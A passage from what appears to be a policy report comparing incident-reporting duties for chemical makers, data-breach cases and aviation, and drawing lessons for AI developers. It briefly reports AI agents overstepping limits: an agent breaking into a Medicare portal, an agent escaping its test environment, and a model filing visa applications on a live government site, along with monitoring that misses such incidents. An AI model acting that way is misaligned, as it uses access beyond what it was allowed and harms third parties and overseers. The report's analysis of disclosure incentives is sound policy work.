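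Poor monitoring therefore protects a company by finding fewer incidents and by making its silence about those it does find look more innocent. Frontier developers are far from 99%. Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents, according to *Deviant Machines*, and its offline monitoring does not cover all internal use. Because silence can be innocent, a share price that drifts down during it does not prove that managers had bad news to hide, as Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024) point out.

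A reporting law can even make a company's silence less suspicious. Once outsiders expect companies to report incidents, they assume that a company that reports none has had none, so a company that breaks the law looks the same as one with a clean record.

### Where the model falls short

The model treats the company as one person, but executives make the decision, and what they stand to lose may differ from what the company does. An executive who might lose her job over a disclosure, and who expects to leave within two years, bears much of D and little of H. Personal liability can reverse this. Under a US law on hazardous substances, failing to report a release can lead to fines or imprisonment. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the threat of prison makes it easier to get people to report, and if inspectors make no mistakes, everyone reports and nobody is imprisoned for silence. Relief for companies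 that report themselves can weaken this threat. Angelucci and Han observe that corporate self-reporting schemes often shield the employees involved as well, while schemes for employees to report on their own account are rare.

Companies also deal with the same regulators repeatedly, so a developer caught hiding one incident can expect officials to doubt everything it tells them afterwards. That raises S well above any fine. But the relationship also gives a company reason to appear open without being so. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models firms that face the threat of stricter rules. These firms "voluntarily" disclose more, but mostly just enough to fend the rules off. Some firms may also leave disclosure to others and still benefit from the lighter regulation.

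Some leaders will report because they want others to be safe. In the model, this motive lowers D. Anthropic reported to the US government that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, and OpenAI volunteered the Medicare breach. If p was low, a company considering only its own interests would have stayed silent in both cases. The companies may have reported out of conscience, or because D was small, since neither incident did much damage. OpenAI was also notifying more than 100 organisations, any of which could have talked, so its p was probably rising fast. We could tell these explanations apart if a company reported an incident with a large D and a low p.

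Heavier sanctions for withholding information can lead to less disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, found that a seller who must compensate buyers for withholding an estimate of an asset's value discloses less often when the damages or the chance of getting caught increases. A likely reason is that buyers pay more for an asset sold without disclosure if they expect compensation later. A fine paid to the state wouldn't have that effect, so this result is weak evidence against fines for AI developers.

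A company's incentive to avoid finding out about problems is more worrying. In a working paper, Dahm, González and Porteiro model an agency that spends money to catch and fine firms that withhold information. In their model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also leads firms to search for less information.

The earlier figures show why. At p = 30%, an incident that the company never discovers costs it $24 million on average, with no sanction because it hid nothing. If the sanction S is above $87 million, a company that discovers the same incident does best to report it, at a cost of $50 million. With a sanction that high, discovering the incident costs the company $26 million more than not discovering it, plus the cost of the search. GM employees who took no notes at safety meetings may have been following a similar logic. Liability relief worth $20 million would cut the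 difference to $6 million, and a company might well pay that to stop a dangerous agent before it did more harm.

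## Chemical makers and the US duty to report substantial risks

Since 1977, section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act has required chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they find evidence that one of their products could do serious harm. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, the provision responded to a concern that manufacturers had not promptly disclosed dangers, such as those of vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic.

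Chemical makers test their products in their own laboratories, so the almost 50-year history of section 8(e) gives some idea of how a duty to report works when the company holds the evidence.

### What companies must report

The duty covers anyone who manufactures, imports, processes or distributes a chemical and obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. Small companies are not exempt. A company may stay silent only if it actually knows that EPA already has adequate information.

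EPA's *Reporting Requirements* defines a substantial risk as one "of considerable concern". Companies have to weigh how serious the effect is against how likely it is. The more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure they need before reporting. For cancer and birth defects, a finding in animals can be enough.

"Reasonably supports" is a much lower bar than proof. Suppose a company finds more tumours in rats fed a new solvent than in untreated rats. Three earlier studies found nothing, and nobody outside the laboratory has touched the solvent. A toxicologist might fairly conclude that it is probably safe, but EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) tells companies not to discount a tumour finding for either reason. They should consider reporting it at once, without an exhaustive assessment and without regard to the solvent's economic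 benefits.

EPA spelled this out because it had found some companies "wrongly discounting" serious findings after weighing them against other evidence. Such weighing is scientifically legitimate, but if a company does it before reporting, EPA never sees the findings the company decided were outweighed.

The statute requires companies to report "immediately". EPA first interpreted this as within 15 working days. In revised guidance, EPA (2003) extended the period by about nine days, to 30 calendar days. According to J. J. Keller's *When and how to submit a substantial risk notice*, companies must telephone at once about emergencies such as spills, but have 90 days to report non-emergency contamination. The guidance is not legally binding, although the statutory duty is.

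The company decides whether a finding meets the trigger. EPA acknowledged in 2003 that the wording calls for "a certain degree of judgment". EHS Daily Advisor's *Why Is There So Much Confusion About TSCA 8(e) Reporting* (2015) says misunderstandings have led some companies to stay silent when they should have reported and others to report when they didn't need to.

Individuals can also be liable. If a company has an internal reporting procedure, the people who run it can face civil or criminal penalties for failing to report. Without one, every officer and employee remains responsible, which gives staff a good reason to want such a procedure.

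The law also partly addresses the temptation not to look for problems. A company has no duty to search for information, but EPA says in its FAQ that it counts as "known" whatever a prudent person in the same position could be expected to know, so deliberately avoiding information is no excuse. This must be hard to enforce against a company that never ran the relevant test.

### The Compliance Audit Program

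In 1991 EPA offered companies a cheap way to own up. Several enforcement cases had suggested that some were breaking the rule, and companies complained that heavy penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. Under the voluntary Compliance Audit Program, a company agreed to search its files, hand in any studies it should have reported, and pay a fixed penalty:

- $15,000 for each study of effects in humans
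- $6,000 for any other study
- no more than $1 million in total

In return, EPA gave up any further claim against the company for reporting those studies late. Kaplow and Shavell analysed this kind of discount for self-reporting three years later. EPA originally wanted all the studies by October 1991 but extended the deadline to February 1992 (EPA 1991).

In all, 123 companies took part. EPA received about 10,500 submissions following the program, an average of 85 per company, according to its 2013 filing *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. Under the cap, the companies together paid at most $123 million.

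Companies appear to have reported far too little before these 10,500 submissions. From 1977 to November 2013, EPA received only about 8,750 other notices, or roughly 240 a year. At that rate, 10,500 submissions would have taken about 44 years to arrive. Even if only a quarter were truly reportable, they would equal 11 years of ordinary reporting.

The 10,500 studies were not necessarily all violations, because the agreement treated every study a company submitted as a violation without EPA first having to show that the company should have reported it. Companies also had good reason to submit studies they weren't sure they had to report. A company reached the $1 million cap with 167 animal studies, and could then submit more at no extra cost and gain protection for each one.

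However, companies may still have withheld some studies. If EPA discovered that a company in the program had done so, it could pursue only the ordinary penalty.

Companies also argued that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that under the old interpretation they had properly left some studies unreported. EPA denied changing it. The companies had a better case on environmental contamination, where EPA suspended part of its guidance in June 1991 because it needed clarifying. EPA eventually decided that the new guidance would differ so much from the old that it should apply only to future reports, and dropped the planned second phase of the program.

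The program is therefore strong evidence that underreporting was widespread, but weak evidence of how much of it was concealment. It did not distinguish studies that a company scientist may have put away because they looked unimportant from studies that a manager may have ordered staff to keep from EPA.

### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont's case shows more clearly what one company knew. It concerned perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), a synthetic compound associated with its Teflon non-stick products. PFOA does not break down in the environment, and researchers had found it in the blood of 95% of Americans tested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

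EPA alleged that DuPont had known of PFOA contamination at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia as early as 1981 and had not reported it. Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration* reports that EPA also said the company had failed to disclose the results of studies into possible birth defects.

EPA learned of the withheld studies from a petition by the Environmental Working Group, a campaigning organisation, according to an advocacy press release, CSRwire's *EPA Fines Teflon Maker DuPont for Chemical Cover-Up* (2005). EPA filed complaints in July and December 2004 that together alleged four violations. Information it obtained after starting the case led to four more counts, according to a copy of EPA's enforcement record kept by AI Analytics. HealthDay's *EPA Fines DuPont $16.5M for Teflon Cover-Up* (2005) reported that seven of the eight alleged violations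 were failures to report data on PFOA over two decades.

DuPont settled in December 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability. The settlement consisted of a $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million that DuPont agreed to spend on environmental projects (EPA, 2005), though press reports often describe the whole amount as a fine. The penalty was the largest that EPA had obtained through its own administrative process.

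DuPont's sales were then above $25 billion a year, so the entire settlement came to less than six hours' revenue. Spread over the two decades in which the company did not report, the penalty was about half a million dollars a year. An executive who had foreseen that penalty in 1981 would have had little financial reason to report.

DuPont can't claim it overlooked the results of its own studies, and two decades is too long to call a delay. The remaining innocent explanation is that its staff sincerely believed the findings did not amount to a substantial risk. No judge ruled on that explanation because the company settled. It is plausible for one finding, but harder to believe for seven separate failures to report over so long a period.

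### 3M's audit

The following year, 3M paid $1,521,481 to settle 244 alleged violations of the same act with EPA. 3M had found the violations itself in an agreed audit of 28 business units and facilities, according to EPA's *3M Company Settlement*. The violations included late reports of substantial risks, failures to notify EPA of new chemicals and other reporting lapses. EPA's *Consent Agreement and Final Order* lists 174 studies that 3M disclosed as a result of the audit. Several violations concerned compounds such as PFOS, a relative of PFOA that 3M had used in its Scotchgard stain repellent, according to a brief Toner News item, *3M to pay $1.5 million for EPA violations*.

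| | DuPont, 2005 | 3M, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| How the case arose | Outside petition, then EPA's investigation | The company's own audit |
| Alleged violations | 8 | 244 |
| Penalty | $10.25 million | $1.52 million |
| Average penalty per violation | About $1.28 million | About $6,200 |

DuPont paid about 200 times as much per violation as 3M. Part of the gap must reflect the seriousness of the allegations, since 3M's list included more routine lapses. But 3M's average is very close to the $6,000 that EPA charged per animal study in 1991, which suggests that companies could still expect lenient treatment if they came forward. 3M neither admitted nor denied breaking the law, and EPA reached a substantive conclusion on only ten of the counts. The number of counts is therefore no better a measure of proven violations than the audit program's 10,500 submissions.

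### The isocyanates lawsuit

The law firm Kasowitz Benson Torres used a whistleblower law to sue BASF, Covestro, Dow and Huntsman over alleged concealment that EPA had not penalised. The companies make isocyanates, chemicals used in paints, adhesives and foams. The firm alleged that from the late 1970s to the early 2000s they had collected evidence that isocyanates harmed people's health but never gave it to EPA, even while taking part in the Compliance Audit Program. The firm, an outsider, drew on documents from earlier civil litigation, according to Midpage's case summary, *Kasowitz Benson Torres LLP v. BASF Corporation* (2017).

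Kasowitz sued the chemical companies under the False Claims Act, which lets a private party bring a case on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Among other things, the act covers anyone who conceals an obligation to give the government money or property. Kasowitz argued that the companies owed both unpaid penalties and the missing risk information, and demanded billions of dollars. The government sided with the companies.

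A federal appeals court rejected both arguments. Judge Henderson (2019), in *United States ex rel. Kasowitz Benson Torres LLP v. BASF Corporation*, explained that EPA may waive the entire penalty, so a company owes nothing until EPA imposes one. EPA's right to be told the information is also not property. If it were, companies could face a False Claims Act case over any breach of the government's many reporting rules.

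The court assumed for the sake of argument that the allegations were true, so it never decided whether the companies had hidden anything. Under its reasoning, a company that conceals a violation so well that EPA never penalises it never owes the money that would support this kind of suit. Employees and outsiders who find withheld studies therefore cannot collect a bounty on this theory and have to persuade EPA to act. Campaign groups, however, can bring citizen suits under the chemicals act, and the National Law Review reports that they are doing so over alleged reporting failures.

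### What EPA does with the reports

EPA staff quickly screen each report to decide whether it deserves more attention or should go to another agency. This screening is not a full risk assessment. In its 2026 update of the government filing, EPA counts 25,222 initial notices from 1977 to mid-December 2025. In recent years, only about 35 companies have submitted an average total of 552 notices a year.

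A company that claims parts of a report as confidential business information must also give EPA a second copy, with those parts removed, that the agency can publish. Under the 1991 program, a company could even keep the chemical's identity confidential and use a generic name in the public copy, so a reader might learn that a chemical causes tumours without learning exactly which one. If a company makes no confidentiality claim, EPA says it posts the report on ChemView, its public database.

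For three years EPA largely failed to publish these reports. It had posted 481 in 2017 and another 569 in 2018, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021). By late 2021 it had received at least 1,240 more and had published only one or two. Some of the reports concerned cancer or brain damage, according to an extract Earthjustice republished under the same title.

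EPA said it stopped posting the data because it lacked the staff and contractors for what it called a very manual process. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting ‘Critically Important’ Chemical Risk Data* (2021) adds that the employee who updated the website had retired, and that EPA said the law did not require it to keep the site up to date. To see the data immediately, people had to visit the agency's headquarters in Washington.

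EPA's own scientists may have lost access as well. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) said that EPA had stopped adding the reports to an easily searchable internal database, which made it difficult for staff to use them in assessing the same chemicals. EPA (2022) said that the notices had always been available inside the agency. Both accounts could be true, since a document can be available and still be very hard to find.

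EPA resumed publishing the reports on 25 January 2022, weeks after PEER sued for the records. By then, more than 1,300 unpublished reports had built up. The chemical companies had kept submitting reports throughout, so the only failure was that EPA did not share them.

The basic system has changed little since. In January 2025 EPA issued a new policy for calculating penalties, the *Interim Consolidated Enforcement Response and Penalty Policy* (2025). In the third quarter of that year it closed 198 administrative cases under all the laws it enforces and assessed just over $9 million in penalties, an average of about $45,000 a case. In its 2026 filing, EPA admits that its reporting guidance, parts of which are more than 20 years old, is out of date. 3M had complained that some passages were confusing, and EPA planned to release a new draft for comment during 2026.

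### Lessons for AI developers

An AI developer also runs private tests and would often have to judge for itself whether a result meets a reporting trigger. EPA best addressed this problem by naming findings, such as tumours in animals, that companies should not explain away before reporting. An AI rule could likewise name an agent's escape from its test environment. OpenAI would then have had to report the Medicare break-in even though its staff thought of it as a "technical situation".

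An amnesty for old incidents would be harder to copy for AI. A toxicology study is a finished document with a title and a date, so a company can search its files for one. Much of an AI developer's evidence is in raw logs that nobody has read, and searching them is expensive, as OpenAI has found.

Chemical regulators can also rely on decades of toxicology standards for comparing treated animals with untreated ones and judging when an increase in tumours is statistically significant. The AI field has no equally settled way to decide when an agent's uninstructed action is "significant", the word US agencies use in defining a control incident. Even with those standards, chemical companies and EPA have argued since the 1970s about what must be reported, so AI developers and their regulators will probably argue more.

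The 30-day deadline would also be too long for AI. A chemical stays the same, so a study of it can remain useful for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months, and a misbehaving agent can reach other systems in hours. OpenAI took at least 29 days to give notice in the Medicare case, which might have been legal under such a rule.

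## Technology firms that hid data breaches, and the rules that followed

A data breach is closer to an AI incident than a toxicology study is, because the evidence is in the company's logs and each week of silence gives a thief more time to use what he took. Three American technology companies kept quiet about such problems for months after they knew:

| | Yahoo | Uber | Google+ |
|---|---|---|---|
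| Theft or flaw | Late 2014 | October 2016 | Flaw open from 2015 to March 2018 |
| Company knew | December 2014 | Mid-November 2016 | March 2018 |
| Public disclosure | 22 September 2016 | 21 November 2017 | 8 October 2018 |
| Time from knowledge to disclosure | About 21 months | About 12 months | About 7 months |

### Yahoo

In December 2014, within days of the break-in, Yahoo's security team learned that Russian hackers had stolen usernames, email addresses, passwords and other personal details, which the team called the company's "crown jewels", according to the US securities regulator (SEC, 2018). The team concluded that the hackers had files on at least 108 million users and probably on all of them. Senior managers and in-house lawyers learned of the theft within days, according to a memo by the law firm Paul Weiss (2018).

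Escalation therefore worked at first. Yahoo told law enforcement and 26 users whom the hackers had specifically targeted, the ABA Journal reports, but it told nobody else for 21 months. Its filings with the SEC described data breaches only as something that might happen, and it didn't tell its auditors or outside lawyers about the theft. While negotiating the sale of its main business to the telecoms company Verizon, Yahoo left the theft out of its account of past breaches, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Issues $35 Million Fine For Alleged Failure To Disclose Data Breach*.

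A committee of Yahoo's board investigated and did not conclude that anyone had intentionally suppressed information. The committee found that the legal team knew enough in 2014 to justify a substantial further inquiry and "did not sufficiently pursue it" (quoted by Pinsent Masons). The general counsel, Ronald Bell, resigned in March 2017 (Vanian, 2017, *Yahoo's Top Lawyer Just Resigned Amid Cybersecurity Mess*).

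The committee was Yahoo's own, so its conclusion deserves some caution. The SEC's case also did not settle whether Yahoo acted intentionally, because the fraud provisions it used cover negligence as well as intent. Yahoo's answer to Verizon looks bad, but the people who drafted it may not have known the full story. Yahoo came closer to concealment than GM did, since its staff understood that thieves had the data, but there is no public proof that anyone decided to hide the theft.

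After Yahoo disclosed the breach, its shares fell 3%, or nearly $1.3 billion, and Verizon cut its purchase price by $350 million. Yahoo also paid $80 million to settle with shareholders, according to Davis Polk's *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in Enforcement*. The SEC fined Yahoo $35 million, a tenth of Verizon's price cut. It was the SEC's first penalty against a listed company for disclosing a breach late.

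Yahoo took more than three years to discover another data theft, which happened in August 2013. It learned of the theft only after law enforcement gave it some of the stolen files in November 2016, and it told users within weeks, in a *Notice of Data Breach* (2016) sent that December. Yahoo's security team had noticed the 2014 theft quickly, but the company took almost two years to tell the public.

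### Uber

There is proof that Uber hid a data breach, which is lacking in Yahoo's case. In October 2016 two hackers got into Uber's private account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. They found login keys there and used them to download data on 57 million riders and drivers, including the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber over a very similar breach in 2014. Joseph Sullivan, the chief security officer, had recently testified to the FTC about how Uber encrypted its data. By 15 November he knew that an intruder had compromised Uber's accounts and might have taken data. Judge McKeown (2025), in *USA v. Sullivan*, describes what he and his staff did next:

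- They paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's "bug bounty" program, which rewards researchers for reporting security flaws.
- They had the hackers sign a non-disclosure agreement that called the theft "research" and omitted the downloaded data.
- Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell the general counsel, although he told other employees that he had.
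- He approved new statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted, when the breach had shown that some of it was not.

Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in 2017. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC then withdrew its pending settlement with Uber and wrote a stricter one.

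In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of knowing about a felony and concealing it. The judge sentenced him to probation. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2026, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

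Sullivan argued on appeal that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The court did not need to decide that. Uber admittedly had such a duty, and a jury that found Sullivan had withheld the information to influence the FTC must also have found that he caused Uber to break it. An executive can therefore be guilty of obstruction even if only the company has a duty to report. The court also held that the non-disclosure agreement could not make the hackers' access lawful after the fact.

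Both crimes have requirements that an AI incident may not meet. Obstruction under this statute requires a pending federal proceeding that the defendant knows about. Misprision requires that someone else committed a felony. If an AI agent breaks into a system without being instructed to, there may be no human felon, and if no agency is investigating yet, there is no proceeding to obstruct. An executive who hid such an event might well escape both charges, though no court has decided this.

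### Google+

In March 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that let outside apps read profile details that users had not made public. The flaw had existed since 2015 and affected up to 500,000 accounts. As many as 438 apps could have exploited it. Google fixed the flaw but told nobody outside the company.

On 8 October the Wall Street Journal reported the flaw and quoted an internal memo warning that disclosure would probably bring "immediate regulatory interest" and comparisons with Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal. An internal committee had decided not to notify users, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had been briefed on the plan. Google announced the flaw the same day and said it would close the consumer version of Google+.

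Google said it had found no evidence of misuse, could not tell exactly which users to inform, and saw nothing those users could do in response. But it kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, so it had little chance of finding misuse from the previous three years.

On the known facts, this was a near miss. Google may have broken no notification law, because those laws generally apply when somebody takes data, and Google had no evidence of that. But people who understood that regulators would care chose not to disclose the flaw, and the memo gives the regulators' interest as a reason. That is stronger evidence of intent than the board committee reported at Yahoo, where the harm was far greater. Shareholders sued Google's parent, Alphabet, for omitting the flaw from its filings, and in 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million, ten times the SEC's penalty against Yahoo.

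### Four notification rules

California passed the first US breach-notification law in 2002, well before these cases. All 50 states now have one, but there is still no comprehensive federal law (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, two months after Google found its flaw. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, and the SEC adopted its own rule in 2023.

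| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2002 law | Somebody unauthorised acquires residents' unencrypted personal data | At first "without unreasonable delay"; since January 2026, 30 days from discovery | Affected residents, and the state attorney general if there are more than 500 | Damages to injured customers |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The company becomes aware of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours where feasible | The national data protection authority | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
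| SEC rule | A listed company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material | Four business days | The public, through a filing | No fixed amount; SEC enforcement |
| CIRCIA | A critical-infrastructure company reasonably believes that a substantial cyber incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | A subpoena, then court action |

CIRCIA's reporting duty does not take effect until CISA issues a final rule. The agency published a draft in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026.

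The deadlines are not directly comparable because they start at different points. The GDPR deadline starts when a company becomes "aware" of a breach, which European regulators take to mean that it is reasonably certain the breach has compromised personal data. The SEC's four days start only when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Companies must decide without unreasonable delay, but one that takes three weeks to judge materiality and then files within four days may have complied.

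Article 33 deals directly with the excuse that an investigation isn't finished. A company can send what it knows within 72 hours and add the rest in stages. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it decides not to report, so that the authority can check its decisions. Under such a rule, Google would have had to explain in writing why an incident did not need reporting, provided that it counted as a breach at all. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax Article 33 to 96 hours and to high-risk breaches only.)

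Who receives a report affects whether and when other countries are warned. Anyone can read an SEC filing, so a foreign government would learn of the incident at the same time as the US government. A report to a data protection authority or to CISA goes to officials, who then have to decide whether to pass it on.

None of the four rules would have made OpenAI report the Medicare break-in. The portal held aggregate Australian figures rather than the personal data that the California and EU laws protect, and OpenAI had no listed shares. More fundamentally, breach laws were written for companies attacked by outsiders, so the duty to report falls mainly on the organisation whose data or systems were compromised. In the Medicare case that was Services Australia, which had not noticed the break-in. Personal data laws also do not cover the theft of a developer's technical secrets, as in the 2023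 intrusion at OpenAI.

### What withheld attacks cost

In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared cyberattacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. In the month the news came out, share values fell by about 3.6% for withheld attacks and 0.7% for disclosed ones.

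Amir and his co-authors conclude that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks, which would have hurt the share price even if disclosed, so the gap between 0.7% and 3.6% may overstate the benefit of disclosure. In the earlier model of the company's decision, 0.7% would be D, the cost of disclosing, and 3.6% would be H, the cost of being found out. A company would then do best to report whenever the chance of exposure exceeded about 19%. If disclosing a severe attack would have cost 3%, that threshold would rise to 83%.

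One study estimates that managers disclose a cyberattack once investors already see about a 40% chance that one has occurred. This fits Dye's 1985 theory, in which companies can hide less of their bad news as outsiders grow more suspicious. The study can't count attacks that nobody discovered, so the total amount of underreporting is still unknown.

Notification laws seem to help the people whose data is stolen, though the benefit is modest. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) compared US states before and after they adopted such laws, using identity thefts reported to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. This result is little evidence of how many companies obeyed. Uber hid its breach 13 years after California's law took effect, even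 though the law covered driver's licence numbers.

### AI incidents in securities filings

Two studies from late 2026 checked whether listed companies report AI incidents to investors. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 US-listed companies, drawing the incidents from a public database built largely on press reports. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

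| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

A reader of the filings could therefore have identified seven of the 307 incidents. That number is slightly uncertain, because a second coder disagreed with the classification of all three incidents in the "legal consequence" row. The general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases, and matched one or the other in the rest.

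Companies mostly disclosed incidents in their filings when the incidents cost a lot of money or led to formal legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges from closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. GM reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 57 generative AI errors appeared in the filings. Only two of the 42 severe incidents did, but the study found too few disclosures to show whether severity affected disclosure.

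The other 300 incidents should not be described as concealed. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that they did not find any of them material or find that any company broke the law. No general US rule required companies to report AI incidents during those years. A dreadful reply from a chatbot can have no noticeable effect on the profits of a company as large as Alphabet, and the company's lawyers can properly leave such an incident out of its disclosures.

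A company that left an incident out of its filings may still have reported it to a regulator. The study did not search regulators' announcements or companies' own websites. Carmakers, for instance, have had to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems to NHTSA since 2021, whatever they tell investors. Conversely, GM's filings discussed Cruise's troubles, but Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had given NHTSA a false report about an October 2023 crash, omitting that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

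The choice of incidents further limits the study. Nearly all of them had already been in the news, so they were the ones companies were least able to hide. An incident known only to a few people inside a company could not have entered the sample. The 97.7% figure measures how poorly securities filings record public incidents, but it cannot be used to estimate how many incidents companies hide.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, used a larger sample and a looser test. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk at all, either before the incident or in its next report. In half the cases, the company had not. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%, close to the other study's 1.3%. The researchers used AI models to classify the incidents and filings, but a human coder who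 checked samples largely agreed with the results.

Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as a chatbot's false statements or an exploited security flaw, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Warnings have become more common, and the share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

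Companies that issue more warnings are not necessarily more candid. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to warn of cyber risks even if they were not especially exposed, and the warnings predicted breaches less well. Yahoo's filings had also warned of the risk of breaches. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies that had already disclosed a risk left the passage unchanged after 45% of incidents and made only unspecific edits after another 44%.

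*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the SEC's cybersecurity model to material AI incidents, such as systematic model failures, major outages, and errors that require compensation or correction for many customers. These are sensible things for investors to know about, but a government would also want to hear of an agent that broke into a foreign network and did no damage, which might not be material to investors.

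Such a rule would also miss companies without listed shares. The two studies left out OpenAI and Anthropic for this reason, although the databases used by Allmendinger and colleagues link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Anthropic's planned share offering would bring it under the SEC's four-day rule. But an incident that cost $50 million would take 0.01% off the value of a developer worth $500 billion, and the developer's lawyers could reasonably advise that the incident was immaterial.

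## What aircraft makers and airlines tell their regulator

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees both aviation workers and the aircraft maker Boeing. Pilots and other workers send the government around 100,000 reports a year about things that went wrong, often including their own mistakes. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its employees had deceived the government about flight-control software involved in two crashes that killed 346 people.

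### Reporting to NASA

Operators must notify the accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), of certain occurrences, according to CFI Notebook's training guide *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. The voluntary system adds mistakes and near misses that would otherwise go unrecorded, but a voluntary report does not replace a compulsory one.

The voluntary system grew out of a case in which one airline's warning did not reach another. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into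 Safer Skies* (2026).

The FAA started a voluntary program in 1975 and asked the space agency NASA to run it. It recognised that pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that enforces the rules, according to the pilots' association AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how it handles a report:

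1. A pilot, mechanic, controller or anyone else describes the event on a form, online or by post. A strip on the form holds the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it, with the name still attached, to the FAA and either the Justice Department or the NTSB.
3. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to an organisation that can fix it.
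4. Analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
5. NASA removes all identifying details and returns the strip to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
6. Analysts add the coded report to a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert, but in 2023, after it passed on a concern about markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" so that crews would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

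A pilot who reports to NASA gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that he broke a rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions. He must have broken the rule inadvertently. The event must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found him in violation during the previous five years. And he must have reported within 10 days of the violation, or of when he knew or should have known about it.

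The FAA does not receive the names and may not use the reports for enforcement, except those about crimes and accidents. A pilot who files therefore gives it no new evidence against himself. The immunity matters only if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, and according to Air Facts Journal, it usually has other information. In the earlier model of a company's decision, these protections make D, the loss from disclosing, close to zero and lower the sanction if the event comes out anyway. Almost any chance of exposure then makes filing worthwhile.

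Airlines that disclose their own violations are protected only if they report before the FAA finds out, whereas a pilot can still file in time after a controller has caught him. Southwest Airlines tried to use this protection after failing to comply with mandatory safety orders on its 737s, but whistleblowers at the FAA had already told the agency, according to AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58*.

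### What the numbers can't measure

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early years. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and has received more than 2.3 million in total.

| Year | Reports to NASA |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2021 | 85,541 |
| 2022 | 95,509 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |

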